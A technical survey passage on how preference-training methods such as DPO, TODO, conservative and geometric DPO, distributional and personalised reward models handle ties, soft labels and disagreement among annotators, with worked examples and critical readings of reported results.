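*A-IPO* (2025) introduces a training method that infers what a user intends, and tests it on prompts about culturally sensitive subjects such as religion, food and regional customs. The method had a win rate of 68.1%, 9.5 points above DPO, which suggests that ordinary DPO leaves room for improvement on such prompts. But the prompts cover both majority and minority norms, and the overall win rate doesn't separate them, so the gain doesn't measure how much DPO had disadvantaged minorities.

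For deployed chatbots, the harm has so far only been inferred. Their developers combine several kinds of training, and some first discard pairs with weak preferences, as Meta did for Llama 3. An unwelcome long answer may result from a majority label, the reference model's tendencies or a written rule about style. To separate these causes, a developer could train two copies of a large model, varying only the treatment of contested pairs, and ask people on both sides of the original disagreements to rate the answers.

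## Training with ties, soft labels and preference strength

A developer can adapt the training loss to tied or contested pairs instead of discarding them or picking an arbitrary winner. The loss can include a tie as a third outcome, use a target between 0 and 1 instead of a single winner, or depend on how strong the preference was. These methods change how far an unclear pair moves the model, and sometimes in which direction, but they don't use information about who disagrees with whom.

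### Two models with a third outcome

The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that a judge perceives the difference between two items imperfectly and names a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold $\alpha$. If $m$ is the reward margin of response A over response B, the chances that A wins, that B wins and that they tie are

$$P(A) = \sigma(m-\alpha), \qquad P(B) = \sigma(-m-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(A) - P(B)$$

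When the threshold $\alpha$ is 0, there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. A higher threshold produces more ties, and the better response also wins a larger share of the comparisons that have a winner.

Davidson's model, from 1970, avoids this side effect. It keeps the odds of A winning rather than B at $e^m$, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

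$$P(A) = \frac{e^{m/2}}{e^{m/2}+e^{-m/2}+2\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu}{e^{m/2}+e^{-m/2}+2\nu}$$

The parameter $\nu$ sets how common ties are. Chen and colleagues chose $\alpha = \ln 3$ (about 1.10) and $\nu = 1$, so two responses with equal rewards tie half the time in both models.

| Margin of A over B | Model | A wins | B wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bradley–Terry | 50% | 50% | – |
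| 0 | Rao–Kupper | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0 | Davidson | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | Bradley–Terry | 73.1% | 26.9% | – |
| 1 | Rao–Kupper | 47.5% | 10.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | Davidson | 38.7% | 14.3% | 47.0% |
| 3 | Bradley–Terry | 95.3% | 4.7% | – |
| 3 | Rao–Kupper | 87.0% | 1.6% | 11.4% |
| 3 | Davidson | 66.8% | 3.3% | 29.8% |

At a margin of 1, A wins 73% of the decided comparisons in Davidson's model, as in Bradley–Terry, but 81% in Rao–Kupper. The share of ties also falls more slowly in Davidson's model than in Rao–Kupper as the margin grows.

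### Adding ties to DPO

Both models use only the reward margin, so they work with DPO. Chen and colleagues put the DPO margin into each model and called the results DPO-RK and DPO-D. Guo and colleagues also started from the Rao–Kupper model, so their method, TODO (tie-rank oriented direct preference optimization), has a loss of the same form as DPO-RK.

For a clear preference, the TODO loss is $-\log\sigma(m-\alpha)$. This pushes the margin up slightly harder than ordinary DPO does, with a weight of 0.62 instead of 0.50 at a margin of zero if $\alpha$ is 0.5. For a tie, the loss is $-\log P(\text{tie})$, and the push on the margin is

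$$\sigma(\alpha - m) - \sigma(\alpha + m)$$

This is zero when the two responses have equal rewards, negative when A's reward is higher and positive when B's is higher. So TODO, unlike ordinary DPO, stops updating the model on a tied pair once the rewards are equal. Every margin is zero when training starts, so tied pairs have no effect until training on other pairs makes their rewards unequal.

Guo and colleagues also suggest that TODO learns the content and format of both tied responses. The gradient doesn't support this, because it always raises the log-probability of one response and lowers that of the other with equal weight.

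Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B were trained on sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs with different shares of equal-score ties. All the sets were the same size, so those with more ties had fewer clear preferences. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
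| 10% | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| 20% | 70.8 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| 30% | 65.6 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 71.1 |

TODO scored higher than DPO in all eight comparisons, but ties can't account for the whole advantage. Its largest lead, 4.8 points with Mistral, came from training on data without ties, where TODO differs from DPO only in the offset $\alpha$. The Mistral results for ordinary DPO are also erratic. Replacing a tenth of the clear preferences with ties raised the score by more than four points, and replacing three tenths lowered it again.

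On other measures, ties had mixed effects on ordinary DPO. When a fifth of the UltraFeedback pairs were ties, Mistral's accuracy in predicting clear preferences fell from 76.4% to 75.0%, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation that GPT-4 marks out of 10, fell from 5.94 to 5.55. With 17% ties in Chatbot Arena data, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.3%, but the MT-Bench score rose from 5.50 to 5.71. With the same Arena ties, TODO's accuracy rose from 76.8% to 78.5% and its MT-Bench score from 5.52 to 5.83. This result is the most relevant to human data because Chatbot Arena's users declared those ties themselves.

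The paper gives $\alpha$ as 0.5, but the TODO figures in this last comparison match its runs with $\alpha = 0.1$. At that value, the Rao–Kupper model predicts that even equally good responses tie only 5% of the time, far below the share of ties in the training data. So $\alpha$ was a setting that made training work well, not an estimate of how often people see no difference.

Chen and colleagues found a clearer drawback to adding ties to ordinary DPO. In translation and summarisation experiments, they added tied pairs to the clear ones without replacing any. For translation, they used the best and worst of 32 versions of each sentence as the clear pair and the two versions with the closest scores as the tie, labelling the slightly higher-scoring one the winner. For summarisation, they treated the pair with the smallest margin under an earlier DPO model as the tie.

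Adding ties to the training data made ordinary DPO perform worse in all three tests, at nearly every distance from the reference model, though it also kept the trained model closer to the reference. DPO-RK and DPO-D, trained on the same mixture of clear and tied pairs, performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs, and still moved less far from the reference. Ties therefore did no harm when the loss treated them as ties, but they helped only by keeping the model closer to the reference and did not improve translations or summaries.

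### Soft labels

Conservative DPO replaces the recorded winner with a soft label, a target between 0 and 1. As with training on every annotator's vote, a target of 0.75 leads to a margin of 1.10. Label smoothing is the special case where every pair gets the same target.

If several people labelled a pair, the target can be their vote share. With only one annotator, a developer can use that person's stated confidence but must decide what number "slightly better" stands for. The choice matters because a target of 0.6 leads to a margin of 0.41, while a target of 0.75 leads to a margin almost three times as large.

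Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, argue that conservative DPO holds a model back when many labels are only moderately confident. Their alternative, geometric DPO, replaces the probability of the preferred response with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, and does the reverse for the other response. If $\hat p \ge 0.5$ is the soft label of the preferred response, the loss simplifies to

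$$L = -\log \sigma\big((2\hat p - 1)\,m\big)$$

With a 3–1 vote, $\hat p$ is 0.75 and geometric DPO multiplies the margin by one half. At a margin of zero, conservative and geometric DPO both push the margin up with a weight of 0.25. Conservative DPO stops at a margin of 1.10 and lowers any margin above that. Geometric DPO still pushes up with a weight of 0.09 at a margin of 3, so the dissenting vote slows training on the majority's choice but does not limit the margin. With an even vote, the factor in geometric DPO is zero and the pair has no effect at any margin.

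In their experiments, the researchers used a large Google model, PaLM 2-L, to produce the soft labels. They gave it both responses and turned the probabilities it assigned to "(1)" and "(2)" as the better answer into a label, averaged over both orders of the responses. They then trained a smaller model, PaLM 2-XS, with each method. The table shows how often PaLM 2-L preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4's. Plasma Plan is a set of everyday planning tasks, such as going to see a film.

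| Task | Before preference training | DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | 3.8% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| Anthropic, helpful | 5.7% | 16.2% | 16.1% | 19.8% |
| Anthropic, harmless | 31.5% | 41.0% | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| Plasma Plan | 24.5% | 66.2% | 35.7% | 72.4% |

Geometric DPO did best on every task. Conservative DPO never beat ordinary DPO and did far worse on Plasma Plan, even though it predicted the judge's preferences most accurately of the three. Furuta and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between predicting preferences and writing answers. In their tests the model always wrote its most probable answer, and a model that fits moderate preferences accurately can still give the highest probability to a common but mediocre answer.

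This result measures performance according to one judge. PaLM 2-L both labelled the training pairs and judged the answers, and a model gets a higher win rate by following the judge's preferences as firmly as possible. Conservative DPO is designed to limit how firmly a model follows the preferences in its training labels. If those labels had been the votes of a divided public, the win rate could have been lower because the model didn't fully adopt the majority's preferences.

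A judge model's confidence is also a poor substitute for a vote share. On the original pairs from popular datasets, including HH-RLHF, most of PaLM 2-L's labels fell between 0.95 and 1, so Furuta and colleagues had to construct closer pairs to get moderate labels. Two people agree on only about 63% of HH-RLHF pairs, so the judge was evidently confident about many pairs on which people disagree. The researchers leave training on actual human votes to future work.

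### Margins and weights from preference strength

Some methods keep the recorded winner but vary how much each pair counts. Offset DPO, which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell introduced in 2024, requires a larger margin for stronger preferences. Its loss is $-\log\sigma(m-\Delta)$, where $m$ is the model's margin between the two responses and $\Delta$ grows with the difference between their scores. At the start of training, when $m = 0$, the gradient with respect to $m$ has size 0.88 for a pair with $\Delta = 2$ and 0.5 for a pair with $\Delta = 0$. The first pair's gradient falls to 0.5 only when its margin reaches 2. In Guo and colleagues' comparison on UltraFeedback pairs without ties, Offset DPO predicted preferences only slightly better than ordinary DPO (76.8% against 76.4%).

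The difficulty is to find a reliable measure of strength. Kaufmann and colleagues avoid having to convert it into an exact number. Their method, ResponseRank, sorts several comparisons from strongest to weakest preference and trains the reward model to give them margins in that order. It compares only within a suitable group, such as the choices of one annotator, because 20 seconds may be slow for one person and fast for another. For two comparisons with margins $m_1$ (stronger) and $m_2$ (weaker), the loss is

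$$L = -\log\frac{e^{m_1}}{e^{m_1}+e^{m_2}+1} - \log\sigma(m_2)$$

The first term pushes the margin of the stronger preference above both zero and the margin of the weaker one. The second is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for the weaker preference. If a group has only one comparison, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry, so a developer can mix pairs with and without a measure of strength.

Kaufmann and colleagues tried three measures of preference strength on MultiPref and tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, repeating each experiment 30 times. Ranking pairs by how far their four annotators agreed improved the score by 3.0 points over Bradley–Terry, and matched its score with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking by each annotator's stated strength, slight or clear, improved the score by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Ranking by response time worked poorly. MultiPref's annotators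 also answered questions about strength and gave reasons, so the recorded times covered much more than the choice itself.

The poor result for response time matters because Echenique and colleagues had proposed it as a way to learn how much people care. Response time may still work with a simpler form. For now, agreement between annotators is the more useful measure, but it requires several labels per pair and treats every pair that divides annotators as a weak preference. A benchmark that tests qualities such as whether an answer keeps to the prompt can't show whether this treatment was right for those pairs. The method also discards ties.

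In *SP2DPO*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use language models to estimate preference strength and give each pair its own value of $\beta$ in the DPO loss. For each of about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, three models, each using three different prompts, rate the size of the difference between the two responses and their own confidence that the difference is real and the label is right. Both ratings run from 0 to 1, and their product determines $\beta$, which ranges from 0.03 to 0.3. If the difference is 0.8 and the confidence 0.9, the product is 0.72 and $\beta$ is about 0.22.

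The researchers point out that changing $\beta$ for a pair is different from multiplying the pair's loss by a weight. Let $d$ be the change in the log-odds between the two responses since training began. The gradient of the loss with respect to $d$ has size $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta d)$. A weight multiplies this gradient by the same factor at every $d$, whereas $\beta$ also changes how quickly the gradient shrinks as $d$ grows.

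| Change in log-odds, $d$ | Push with β = 0.03 | Push with β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | 0.150 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| 20 | 0.011 | 0.001 |

At the start of training, a clear pair has ten times as much influence on the model as an unclear one. Once $d$ passes about 10, the unclear pair has more influence, so a low $\beta$ limits the effect of doubtful labels only earlier in training.

He and colleagues compared the method with ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers and a correction removes the advantage of longer answers. They tried three values of $\beta$ for ordinary DPO and kept the best.

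| Trained model | DPO, best single β | Random β for each pair | All ratings combined | Best version of the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.45 | 6.02 | 6.82 | 7.55 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.08 | 39.35 | 41.02 | 42.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.57 | – | – | 31.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.80 | 32.02 | 34.19 | 34.19 |

The ratings contain useful information, since combining them always beat assigning $\beta$ at random. But the combined version, the method's default, did not beat ordinary DPO on any of the three models for which the researchers report it. The best version beat ordinary DPO on two of four models, by 0.1 and 1.1 points, but the researchers chose that version from at least nine combinations of rating model and prompt by its score on the same benchmark. A developer using the method would not need to search for the right $\beta$, but would need language models to rate the whole dataset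 and shouldn't expect better answers.

Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, have the same aim but change the loss in the opposite direction. They use an ensemble of models to estimate each response's uncertainty $u$, then multiply its reward in the DPO loss by $e^{u/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls the size of the effect. If both responses are equally uncertain, this works like a larger $\beta$, so the pair's gradient starts larger but shrinks sooner. A simpler version adds the difference between the two uncertainties to the margin, but equal uncertainties then cancel, so an ambiguous pair keeps its full influence. They report better overall results than ordinary DPO with GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, on HH-RLHF. Whether a smaller or larger $\beta$ is better for doubtful pairs probably depends on how long training continues.

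### When "no difference" is the right target

A tie, an even vote and a label with 50% confidence can all tell the model that two responses are equally good. In the Rao–Kupper model, ties and even votes are not merely similar. Its formula for a tie can be rewritten as

$$P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha}-1)\,P(A)\,P(B)$$

In TODO and DPO-RK, the loss for a tie equals the loss for a vote for A plus the loss for a vote for B, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. One tie therefore has the same effect on the model as two annotators, one voting for A and the other for B.

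Davidson's model has a similar property. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, explain that the model's estimates depend only on the total number of ties and each item's wins plus half its ties. With $\nu$ fixed in advance, as in DPO-D, two ties count the same as one vote for each response. DPO-D would therefore treat two pancake recipes the same way whether 100 people called them equally good or 50 people firmly preferred each one.

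Confidence ratings can also conflate disagreement with labeling error. He and colleagues tell their rating models to give low confidence when a preference is "debatable or plausibly mislabeled". A disputed foie gras recipe and a misclick on a pair with an obvious winner could then get the same low $\beta$.

Equal rewards are the right target when annotators are nearly indifferent, as with the recipes that differ only in saying "stir" or "mix".

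Soft labels are the wrong target when annotators disagree because of errors. Suppose all four annotators of a pair want the same response, each response is equally likely to be the one they want, and each annotator clicks the wrong one 10% of the time. After a 3–1 vote, the odds that the majority is right are 81 to 1, so a soft label of 0.75 makes the model much less certain than it should be. A 2–2 vote gives a developer no information about which response is better, so the developer needs to check the pair or ask more people.

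Annotators' lack of preference doesn't show that two responses are equally good. People who never cook may split evenly between two recipes for an unfamiliar dish, even though a cook would see that one fails. Training a model to treat the recipes as equal would teach it a judgment that neither the cook nor the annotators hold.

When annotators are stably split between two answers, giving both answers equal rewards is a compromise. Equal rewards match the average preference if both sides care equally, but DPO then keeps the reference model's odds between the two answers. If the reference model nearly always declines the foie gras request, the trained model will too, even though half of the annotators wanted the recipe. The reference model's odds also carry over in the "stir" or "mix" case, but there the choice doesn't matter to anyone.

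Discarding an unclear pair has a different effect from training the model to score its two responses equally. The table shows how strongly each treatment pushes the margin between the scores, with negative numbers indicating a push back towards zero.

| Treatment of a tie or even vote | At a margin of 0 | At a margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, stored as a win | +0.50 | +0.05 |
| Discarded | 0 | 0 |
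| Geometric DPO, soft label 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Conservative DPO, soft label 0.5 | 0 | −0.45 |
| DPO-D, tie (ν = 1) | 0 | −0.32 |
| TODO, tie (α = 0.5) | 0 | −0.89 |

If a tied pair is discarded, its margin depends on what the model learns from other pairs. Chen and colleagues measured this on held-out translation pairs, with $\beta = 0.1$. After ordinary DPO on clear pairs only, the margins on ties averaged 0.7 with a standard deviation of 13.2, so the model gave most ties a preference probability close to 0 or 1. After DPO-RK, the average was 0.0 and the standard deviation 1.3, but the margins on clear pairs were also smaller, averaging 2.9 instead of 8.2.

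When ties come from near-indifference, this is a reason to keep them, at least if the developer doesn't want the model to develop strong habits where people have no preference. When they come from errors or missing preferences, discarding them is safer, because clearer labels on similar pairs can then determine the margin. When annotators are stably split, neither treatment settles the dispute. If the developer discards the foie gras pair, the model's answer will depend on what annotators preferred in other requests, and if the developer trains the two responses to stay equal, it will depend on the reference model.

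## Training that represents disagreement among people

A model trained with soft labels or ties learns a margin near zero both when annotators are stably split over a pair and when nobody cares about it. Several research groups have tried to make models learn the split itself, by predicting a spread of rewards for each response, by training a set of different reward functions, or by giving the model the group or person behind each preference as input.

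To compare these methods, suppose a preference pair consists of a short pancake recipe and a long one with explanations. Half of all annotators firmly prefer the short recipe, half firmly prefer the long one, and all would give the same answer next month.

### Rewards with a spread

A distributional reward model predicts a range of rewards for a response instead of one number. Zhang and colleagues use a bell curve with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response. The mean stands for how good people find the response on average, and the standard deviation for how much they differ. The difference between the rewards of responses A and B then also follows a bell curve:

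$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

The correlation $\rho$ accounts for similarity between responses. If two recipes differ only in saying "stir" or "mix", a person who dislikes one will dislike the other, so the difference between the recipes' rewards varies little from person to person, even if people disagree about each recipe. During training, Zhang and colleagues set $\rho$ to the share of annotators who declared a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1.

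Fixed cut-offs turn the difference into a label. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and anything larger is a significant preference for A. The same cut-offs, with the sign reversed, apply to B. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted share of each label matches its share among the annotators' labels as closely as possible.

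For the invented pair, the two means are equal. What the model predicts then depends on the standard deviation of the difference.

| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference, either way | Significant preference, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 31% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 20% | 35% | 45% |
| 5 | 8% | 16% | 76% |

The first row describes people who are nearly indifferent, and the last comes close to describing two groups with firm, opposing preferences. The fit to the invented pair improves as the spread grows, but it is never exact, because a bell curve is highest in the middle, where the invented pair has nobody.

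Zhang and colleagues detect diverging pairs by looking for a small gap between the means together with large standard deviations. The detection scores in the table use the same scale as before, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Accuracy is the share of individual labels that the model predicts correctly.

| Reward model | Detection, MultiPref | Detection, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
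|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Mean and variance, earlier training method | 0.549 | 0.573 | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| Mean and variance, Zhang and colleagues' method | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Classifier of scores from 1 to 5 | – | 0.648 | – | 65.9% |

The earlier method, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, ignores ties and strength of preference and treats the two rewards as independent. The new method predicts preferences much better, but its lead in detection on HelpSteer2 is too small to be strong evidence with 500 test pairs.

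Even the best of these scores is modest. If the values a model assigns to diverging pairs and to other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with a score of 0.615 that catches half of the diverging pairs also flags about a third of the others, and one with a score of 0.648 flags about 30%. These detectors are accurate enough to help choose which pairs to show to more annotators, but not to determine which pairs divide people.

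The classifier in the last row predicts what share of annotators would give a response each score from 1 to 5. It can represent two evenly split camps exactly by putting half of the probability on 1 and half on 5. Zhang and colleagues measure how divisive a response is by multiplying those two probabilities, which gives such a response the maximum of 0.25. But suppose each camp in the invented pair gives its favourite recipe a 5 and the other a 3. Nobody gives a 1, so the product is zero and the measure misses a disagreement that divides the whole population.

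### Fixing the scale of the spread

A spread is hard to learn from votes alone. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that if a developer records only which response won, multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. Rewards of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 predict that the first response wins 76% of the time, and so do rewards of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10. The problem is worse for the invented pair, because its means are equal and the predicted vote is 50–50 whatever the spread. Zhang and colleagues' cut-offs avoid the scaling problem because they have fixed values and use ties and strength of preference.

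Fang and colleagues add a second kind of label, which they call an anchor. Each response gets a judgement of whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and whether it exceeds a high one $\tau_2$. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the chances of passing, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the corresponding points on the standard bell curve, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

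where $r$ is the mean reward and $s$ its standard deviation. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people think a recipe passes the low threshold and 16% think it passes the high one, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 3.9. More people now call the recipe bad and more call it good.

In the experiments, however, the anchor judgements came from a Skywork reward model or one of two DeepSeek language models, not from people. Each model scored every response, and the researchers set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of its scores. Each response therefore got a single label of low, middle or high from one model, which can't show how much people disagree about it. The proof assumes that anchors and votes come from the same underlying judgements, which is doubtful here.

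The table shows the accuracy of 8-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref. RewardBench consists of pairs of answers in which one is accepted as better, while PPE-P consists of human preferences.

| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE-P |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 69.0% | 59.9% |
| Bradley–Terry, vote shares | 72.6% | 60.4% |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 78.3% | 60.9% |
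| With Skywork anchors | 82.9% | 61.3% |
| With DeepSeek-V4-Pro anchors | 80.7% | 60.5% |
| With DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors | 83.1% | 61.0% |

Anchors helped on RewardBench but made almost no difference on human preferences. For models trained on HelpSteer2, they made little difference on RewardBench either (87.6% to 88.8% with anchors, 88.2% without). Part of the gain on MultiPref may come from a stronger judge's opinion of the answers, since the Skywork model alone scores 93.1% on RewardBench. Fang and colleagues did not give the same anchor labels to a model without variances, so their results can't separate this effect from the effect of modelling variances. Copying the judge can't explain all of the gain, because the model with DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself (81.7%).

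The method also excludes the invented pair from training. Fang and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each response and discard every pair whose votes split evenly, so they drop any MultiPref pair with a 2–2 vote or four ties.

They use the learned spread mostly to avoid risk. In one test, a language model wrote up to 64 answers to each prompt, and the reward model chose among them by a low percentile of the predicted reward instead of the mean. The lower the percentile, the higher a separate reward model scored the chosen answers. Suppose the short and long recipes both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4, and a medium one that nobody loves has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. At the 10th percentile, the medium recipe scores about −2.3 and the other two about −5.1, so the medium one is chosen. This may be a sensible compromise, but neither group gets the recipe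 it wanted.

In *FGD-Align*, Pan, Yu and colleagues instead want the model to give both responses in a contested pair a probability near 0.5. They convert each label to a number, such as 0.9 for "clearly better" and 0.5 for a tie, combine the numbers and use the result as a soft label in DPO. Like other soft labels, this keeps the model from favoring either response in such pairs but doesn't record that people disagree.

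### Sets of reward functions

Halpern and colleagues replace the single reward function with a small set, each member of which has a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the weighted share of functions that prefer A equals the share of people who prefer A. They measure the departure from this by the average of

$$\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}[r_j(A) > r_j(B)] - p\Big)^2$$

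over pairs, where $r_j$ is one of the $k$ functions, $\alpha_j$ is its weight, $p$ is the vote share of A and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Two functions with weights of one half, one preferring the short recipe and one the long, fit the invented pair perfectly. Any single function that ranks one recipe above the other has an error of 0.25.

Their main theorem is that about $1/\varepsilon$ functions can reduce the average error to $\varepsilon$, however many people there are. The reason is much the same as for opinion polls. If a developer could draw $k$ people at random and copy each one's preferences into a function, the expected squared error would be at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 functions, this bound is 0.01, which corresponds to missing the vote share by about ten percentage points.

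But nobody can observe a person's complete preferences, so the functions have to come from the votes. Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set, assuming the computer science conjecture that P and NP differ is true. This holds even with a single prompt and exact vote shares. In practice, they train one function at a time, each on the errors left by the earlier ones.

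On the invented pair, the first function is trained toward a margin of zero but will end up scoring one recipe slightly higher, say the short one. Calibration depends only on which response ranks higher, so the set now predicts a 100% vote for the short recipe, 50 points too high. The second function corrects this by scoring the long recipe much higher, and the final step gives both functions a weight of one half. The predicted vote share is now right, but the first function's margin is small and the second's is large. That imbalance would matter if a developer trained a language model on each function.

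Halpern and colleagues trained sets of up to eight functions on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, Reddit TL;DR and the model-labelled PersonalLLM. On held-out prompts, sets of two to four functions already had lower error than the best possible single function, which always picks the majority's choice. Improvement tapered off after about six functions.

Beating a unanimous prediction is a low bar on heavily contested data, because an even split is closer to the true vote whenever the majority is smaller than 75%. A set containing only one function and its exact reverse, equally weighted, predicts an even split for every pair and does not identify which pairs divide people. The result for Reddit TL;DR is more impressive because the average majority there is 84%, so always predicting an even split would do worse than predicting unanimity.

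The functions also needn't match any person's preferences. Suppose people split evenly on whether a recipe should be short or long, and evenly on whether it should be a list or prose. One calibrated set has a function that favors short lists and another that favors long prose, while a second calibrated set has functions for short prose and long lists. Separate votes on length and layout fit both sets equally well. If a developer picks the first set, no function will match a user who wants short prose. Halpern and colleagues accept this and don't claim to recover the true mixture of preferences.

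### Objectives for groups and individuals

A model can learn opposite preferences without contradiction if it knows which one applies. Yao and colleagues, who showed that DPO pushes minority opinions towards extinction, build this into a method called group distributional preference optimization. The model first writes a belief, such as "very bad job", and then a response that expresses it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_b p(b \mid x)\;p(y \mid b, x)$$

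One part of the loss makes the probabilities of the beliefs $b$ match their shares in the group. The other is a DPO loss with the belief included in the prompt. For the invented pair, the beliefs would be "short is better" and "long is better", each with a probability of one half. The short recipe is the chosen response when the prompt contains the first belief, and the long recipe is the chosen response when it contains the second, so both margins can be positive.

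In the simulated dialogues about global issues, Yao and colleagues measured the distance between the model's beliefs and the survey answers, where zero means a perfect match.

| Country | Ordinary fine-tuning | DPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

These figures are for Pythia-2.8B and describe the belief the model states before it responds. According to GPT-4o, only 57% to 59% of the responses contained that belief. The right mix of stated beliefs therefore doesn't guarantee the right mix of opinions in the responses.

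The method also worked on Amazon customers' reviews of 692 films, with the star rating treated as the customer's belief. The ratings show real variation between people, but the customers weren't comparing responses. The chosen text was one customer's review, and the rejected text was a review of the same film that gave a different rating. Ordinary preference data contain no stated beliefs, so a developer would first have to infer them. The method also needs a separate model for each group.

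#### Protecting the worst-off group

Another approach, Group Robust Preference Optimization (Ramesh and others, 2024), trains a single model to minimise the loss of whichever group has the largest loss, according to *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026). On the invented pair, its best margin is zero, because moving it in either direction increases one camp's loss.

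The worst-group rule differs from ordinary training when the split is uneven. If 70% of people prefer the short recipe, a model trained on all votes learns a margin of 0.85, where the loss is 0.36 for the majority and 1.20 for the minority. The worst-group rule sets the margin to zero, where both losses are 0.69. It would do the same if the minority were 1%, so it protects small groups but also lets any group, however small, cancel everyone else's preference.

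#### A reward model for each person

Personalised reward models learn what each user wants. PAL (Daiwei Chen and others, 2025) represents a person as a weighted mixture of a few typical sets of preferences, which the model learns from the data. In a simplified version with two sets, applied to the invented pair, the first set gives the short recipe a margin of 2 and the second gives it a margin of −2. A user with 80% of the weight on the first set gets a margin of 1.2, so the model predicts a 77% chance that they will choose the short recipe. The model can estimate a new user's weights from their answers to only a few questions. VPL (Poddar and others, 2024) has the same aim but compresses a person's choices into a hidden variable.

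This design suits the invented pair best because each camp can get its own recipe. But Oh and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly tested PAL and VPL on synthetic preferences or preferences about images. In a simulation, the researcher decides that there are two types of people, each consistent. Recovering those types shows that a method can find such a pattern, but it doesn't show that the pattern exists among real annotators.

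#### Reward models for countries

Oh and colleagues use PRISM ratings from real annotators in seven countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa. They start from a global reward model and fine-tune a copy for each country. They keep only the pairs on which a country's annotators contradict the global model, then give less weight to the strongest contradictions. If the global model scores the chosen response 2 points below the rejected one, the pair's weight falls to about 0.14 (with the method's temperature set to 1). They reason that labels that strongly contradict the global model are more likely to be errors and could make the country's model too biased.

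| Reward model | All test pairs | Country-specific pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Global model | 58.6% | – |
| Fine-tuned on all of a country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Fine-tuned on contradicting pairs only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Contradicting pairs, weighted and tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

The figures are average accuracies for a small OpenAssistant model. The full method is about one percentage point more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on both tests, but it still correctly predicts fewer than three in ten of the preferences that set a country apart. The version that learned those preferences best was less accurate than random guessing on the country's preferences as a whole. Higher accuracy on the country-specific pairs is not necessarily better, according to Oh and colleagues.

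Training a separate model for each country also doesn't help with the invented pair if both camps are equally common in every country. Each national vote would be 50–50, and each national model would learn a margin of zero. This is probably common, since people within a demographic group disagree almost as much as people in general.

#### Real people and simulated groups

| Method | Source of the disagreement | What the tests measured |
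|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance (Zhang and colleagues) | People | Detection of diverging pairs |
| Anchors (Fang and colleagues) | People in three datasets, reward models in one | Accuracy on benchmarks, scores from a reward model |
| Pairwise calibration (Halpern and colleagues) | People in three datasets, reward models in one | Match with vote shares |
| Group distribution (Yao and colleagues) | Simulated dialogues, real film reviews | Match with the spread of opinions |
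| Country models (Oh and colleagues) | People | Prediction of each country's preferences |
| PAL and VPL | Mostly synthetic or image preferences | Prediction for known and new users |

None of the tests on people's votes asked users on both sides of a split whether they preferred the resulting chatbot.

### How annotators, scales and aggregation change a model

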